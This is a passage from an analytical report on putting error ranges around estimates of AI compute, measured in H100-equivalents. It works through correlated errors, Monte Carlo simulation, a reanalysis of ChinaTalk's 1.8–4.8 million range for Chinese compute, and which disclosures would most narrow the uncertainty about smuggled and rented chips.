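Published models are more useful for setting a minimum. If a developer releases a model that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and analysts know that training lasted 90 days, they can work backward to the number of chips used. The developer must have had about 150,000 H100e working on the model if they ran at 35% of their 16-bit speed, but only 75,000 if they ran at 70%. The safest minimum therefore assumes the highest plausible efficiency.

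## Putting an error range on the total

Each step of the estimate adds an error, and the range around the total depends on both the size of those errors and how they combine. The error sizes in this table come from examples in earlier sections.

| Error | Direction | Rough size | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chip type assumed at a site | Either | Up to 2.5-fold | One cluster |
| Chip count worked out from cost | Either | Threefold | Mostly one cluster |
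| Same site listed twice | Too high | The whole site | One cluster |
| Ratings at different precisions | Either | Twofold | Every cluster with that chip |
| Wrong price per chip | Either | About 9% if the price is 10% off | Every chip of that type |
| Sold chips counted as running | Too high | 27% to 35% | The whole supply count |
| Wrong growth rate for a 21-month-old list | Either | Up to 2.4-fold | Every cluster |
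| Coverage of 10% instead of 20%, or the reverse | Either | Twofold | Every cluster in the group |
| Wrong detection rate for smuggling | Either | Up to eightfold | All smuggled chips |
| Burnt-out chips not subtracted | Too high | Unknown | The whole supply count |

### Why some errors cancel

Suppose a list has 100 clusters of 10,000 H100e each, and each estimate is typically off by 3,000 for reasons that apply only to that cluster. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of clusters. Here that error is 3,000 × √100 = 30,000 H100e, or 3% of the total.

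Now suppose the conversion factor is also 10% too high. Every cluster's estimate is then 10% too high, so the errors don't cancel and the total is 100,000 too high. With 400 clusters instead of 100, the first error would fall to 1.5%, but the second would still be 10%.

Cancellation is weaker when a few clusters dominate. The typical error in the total is

$$\frac{\text{typical error per cluster}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

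where both errors are percentages and *N* is the effective number of clusters, calculated in the same way as the effective number of holders. If one cluster has 30% of the compute and 99 equal ones share the rest, *N* is only 10.5, and the 3% error becomes 9%. Checking the largest sites is therefore the best use of an analyst's time.

Errors can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, while Nvidia disclosed 4 million and 3 million. The model may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers and therefore too little to Blackwells. Its total number of chips is only 2% below Nvidia's, but its total in H100e is 7% below, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e.

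For two errors of size *a* and *b*, the combined error is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2rab}$$

where *r* is the correlation between them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always move together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between its two guesses, one for Google DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and one for its share of Google's internal computing. This gives a range of 32% to 67% for DeepMind's overall share. By the formula above, the range would be about 35% to 64% if the errors were uncorrelated and about 30% to 71% if they were perfectly correlated.

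### A small Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root formulas work best when errors are modest and symmetrical. In more complicated cases, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, such as "90% likely to be between 10% and 22.5%, most likely near the middle", then recalculate the total thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from those distributions. They then sort the totals. The middle one is the median, and removing the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval.

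Take a list of clusters that adds up to 300,000 H100e. Coverage is probably about 15%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 22.5%. The conversion to H100e could also be wrong, so the analyst multiplies the list by a correction of about 1, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.25. Five rounds might look like this:

| Round | Conversion correction | Coverage | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 13% | 2.4 million |
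| 2 | 0.92 | 18% | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 1.10 | 16% | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 0.97 | 11% | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 0.88 | 15% | 1.8 million |

Five rounds are too few for an interval. If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, where a value is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, many thousands of rounds would give a median of 2.0 million and a 90% interval of about 1.3 to 3.2 million. Combining the extreme values of both inputs would give 1.1 to 3.8 million, which is too wide because the inputs rarely both reach their extremes in the same round.

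The simulation handles shared errors correctly only if the analyst draws a single value for each one per round and applies it to every cluster. Drawing a new coverage rate for each of 100 clusters would make the error range too narrow, because most of the coverage error would average out.

Epoch AI faced this problem in its smuggling estimate, which split 2025 into the periods before, during and after the ban on Nvidia's H20. Drawing each period's estimate independently would have made 2025 look more certain than 2024, which had a single draw. Epoch AI therefore added a random factor that raises or lowers all three estimates together.

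### ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million

Aqib Zakaria's ChinaTalk article gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the compute that Chinese organisations can use. The article gives no formula for combining the estimate's four components, but the interval's low and high ends match the sums of the components' low and high ends.

| Component (thousands of H100e) | Central estimate | Distance to low end | Distance to high end |
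|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463 | 68 | 107 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 259 | 893 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904 | 344 | 196 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026 | 426 | 774 |
| **Simple sum** | **2,845** | **1,097** | **1,970** |
| **Square root of the summed squares** | | **609** | **1,203** |

Subtracting and adding the simple sums gives a range of 1.75 to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published interval. This assumes the four errors are perfectly correlated, so that if smuggling is at its low end, legal imports, Chinese production and renting are too. If the errors were independent, all four components would be below their low ends about one time in 160,000.

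If the errors are unrelated, combining them gives a range of 2.2 to 4.0 million, and the published interval has roughly a 99% chance of containing the true total, not 90%.

The smuggling range has the same problem, because Zakaria added the low ends for 2024 and 2025 together (17,500 and 176,000) and did the same with the high ends (780,000 and 565,000). Treating the errors in the two years as unrelated would narrow the range for all Chinese compute a little more, to 2.3–3.9 million.

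The square-root method is an approximation, but a published example suggests it works reasonably well even for lopsided ranges. Epoch AI lists other researchers' estimates of 136,000 smuggled chips in 2024 (17,000 to 772,000) and 216,000 in 2025 (123,000 to 388,000). The square-root method gives a combined range of 201,000 to 1.01 million, compared with Epoch AI's range of 191,000 to 1.01 million for the two years together.

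However, Epoch AI's combined median is 378,000 chips, 7% more than the sum of the two medians. The long upper tails raise the combined median, as they did when Epoch AI blended its two smuggling estimates, and the square-root method leaves out this effect. Roughly adjusting for it raises ChinaTalk's central estimate by about 100,000 H100e and moves the unrelated-errors interval to about 2.3 to 4.1 million.

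The method also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is only partly true. The smuggling and rental estimates both include an allowance for unreported activity, so if analysts generally overestimate such activity, both figures are too high. But some chips that went missing in Southeast Asia could have been either smuggled or rented, and putting them in the wrong category would raise one figure and lower the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of components, the interval would be 2.1 to 4.3 million.

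Treating the errors as unrelated, or only weakly related, is better justified than adding the ends of the ranges, because the components draw on largely different evidence: company accounts, smuggling cases, production estimates and cloud projects. A wider interval could still be sensible, because none of these calculations covers a mistake in the method, such as counting rental capacity that doesn't exist. Zakaria wrote that he was confident only of the order of magnitude, which suggests he was less certain than his interval implies. An allowance for such mistakes should be a separate, stated step, so that readers can change it.

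The same calculation for compute inside China, without the rented chips, gives 1.8 million with an interval of 1.4 to 2.7 million. China's official figure for the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.61 million, is well inside that interval.

### Which inputs matter most

A new piece of evidence can change one component a lot without changing the total much. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, but that added less than 3% to the total.

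A newly discovered smuggling case may not justify raising the estimate. The simplified version of Epoch AI's diversion method gave about 900,000 H100e. If a new case of 50,000 H100e is discovered and the detection rate stays at 25%, the estimate rises by 160,000. But the original estimate already included undiscovered smuggling, which made up most of the total. If the new case was part of that, the detection rate rises to 29% and the total doesn't change. Analysts have to decide which explanation is more likely for each new case.

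The workload estimate is more sensitive. Changing fleet utilisation by one percentage point moves ChinaTalk's published total by 186,000 H100e, more than twice the effect of the indictment. In the corrected version, each point moves the total by about 90,000 H100e on average, but the total is also half as large. Nick Corvino's evidence for a rate of 20% isn't precise enough to rule out 19%, or probably 15%.

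It is better to vary each input across its own plausible range, with the rest fixed, than to compare the effects of a one-percentage-point change, which is large for some inputs and tiny for others. In Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, rounding in OpenAI's disclosed power capacity changes the result by less than 2%. The allowance for power used by equipment outside the servers ranges from zero to 35%, which changes the result from 1.98 million to 1.47 million. A more exact power figure from OpenAI would therefore help much less than information about its equipment.

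### Ratios between countries

The ratio between two national totals can be more certain than either total if both have the same error. If an analyst updates the American and Chinese totals from March 2025 to December 2026 without knowing whether compute grew by a factor of 2.0 or 3.3 a year, each total is uncertain by a factor of 2.4. But if both countries grew at the same rate, that uncertainty cancels out of the ratio. Uncertainty about coverage also cancels, but only if the coverage rate is the same in both countries.

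When the errors are unrelated, the ratio between two countries' totals is less certain than either total. The United States hosted about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, eight times China's 1.8 million. If the American figure could be off by 10% and China's interval is 1.4 to 2.7 million, the ratio is between about 5 and 11. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate for China, so knowing the American total exactly would barely narrow the range.

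Errors that lower one country's total and raise the other's distort the ratio between them even more. If 500,000 H100e counted in the United States had gone to China, the American total would fall to 13.9 million and the Chinese total would rise to 2.3 million, reducing the ratio from 8 to 6. Such an error is realistic if re-exports from the United States are as large as Nanos and colleagues believe.

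The unit can also change the comparison between countries. 何映辰 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* that, by Epoch AI's customs data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. An estimate should therefore specify its unit, and its error range should not include this difference, because it isn't an error.

Forecasts of the ratio depend on different inputs than today's estimate does. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that if Washington strictly enforced controls on smuggling, renting and H200 exports, the United States would have 12 times as much compute in 2027, instead of 6 times. With the same enforcement, the ratio in 2030 would be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make,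 which adds little to the uncertainty about today's total.

### What to publish with an estimate

Other people can check and update an estimate if its author publishes:

- what the total counts, in which unit and precision, for what date, and above what minimum size;
- the version of each dataset and the day of download;
- the central value, range and shape of every uncertain input, with the evidence for it;
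- which errors move together, and how strongly;
- how far the total moves when each input crosses its range;
- which outside figures the author used to adjust the estimate, and which only to check it;
- the code, and a dated list of changes.

Epoch AI's documentation for its estimates of AI developers' compute comes close to this. It lists each input with a median and a 90% interval, links to the code, and notes where the treatment of errors is simplified. For example, Epoch AI sampled Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, which gives a total of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. Adding the ends of the two separate ranges would have given 4.0 to 6.1 million. The documentation explains that the errors could be correlated in either direction, and a reader who disagrees with treating them as independent can recalculate the range.

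Readers need a simulation's code because the written description can contain mistakes. The main text of Epoch AI's smuggling report gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The detection rate is the most important input on the diversion side of the estimate, and readers have to check the code to find out which range the simulation used.

A list of changes also shows when a check is no longer independent. Epoch AI found that its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip count too low. Fixing the bug pushed the number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its original value. The adjustment is reasonable, but it partly explains why the model now agrees with Nvidia's figure for those chips.

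### Which disclosures would help most

The components of ChinaTalk's estimate also show where better information would help most. This table assumes that the errors are unrelated and that someone learns the exact value of one component, which turns out to equal its central estimate.

| Component known exactly | 90% interval (H100e) | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2–4.0 million | – |
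| Legal imports | 2.2–4.0 million | Under 1% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 2.3–4.0 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 2.3–3.7 million | 25% |
| Rented capacity abroad | 2.4–3.8 million | 25% |
| Smuggled and rented | 2.5–3.1 million | 68% |

Learning about both smuggling and renting narrows the range by much more than the sum of the reductions from learning about each alone, because one large remaining error is enough to keep the range wide. Several Chinese chip makers plan to list on stock exchanges, and their prospectuses should improve the production figures, but that would do little to narrow the range for the total.

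For rented chips, the most useful disclosure would come from customer checks by cloud companies. ChinaTalk calls for the "know your customer" rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and for a way to make Nvidia tell the government who uses its chips at foreign-owned cloud companies in Southeast Asia. For a national estimate, each cloud company could report how much compute it rents to customers headquartered in each country, without naming them. China's total would still leave out Chinese companies that rent through foreign front companies.

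Disclosure in public accounts can greatly narrow the error range. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity every quarter, and the top of Epoch AI's interval for CoreWeave's chips is only 6% above the bottom. That interval may be too narrow, but the top of the interval for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

Mandatory reporting of large clusters would improve cluster lists, because analysts could measure coverage instead of guessing it. It could also help them estimate smuggling. Nanos and colleagues compare the chips leaving manufacturers with those installed in data centres outside China, and find that many are missing. But this method subtracts one very large number from another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a 5% error in either number is about 650,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Reporting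 would have to be almost complete for the difference to give a useful estimate of smuggling.

Inspecting a few suspicious buyers would be quicker. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites amount to about 111,000 H100e, or 39% of the compute in all known diversion cases. In the simplified calculation, removing them would cut estimated smuggling from about 900,000 to 550,000 H100e. Locating those chips would improve the estimate more than most new datasets could.
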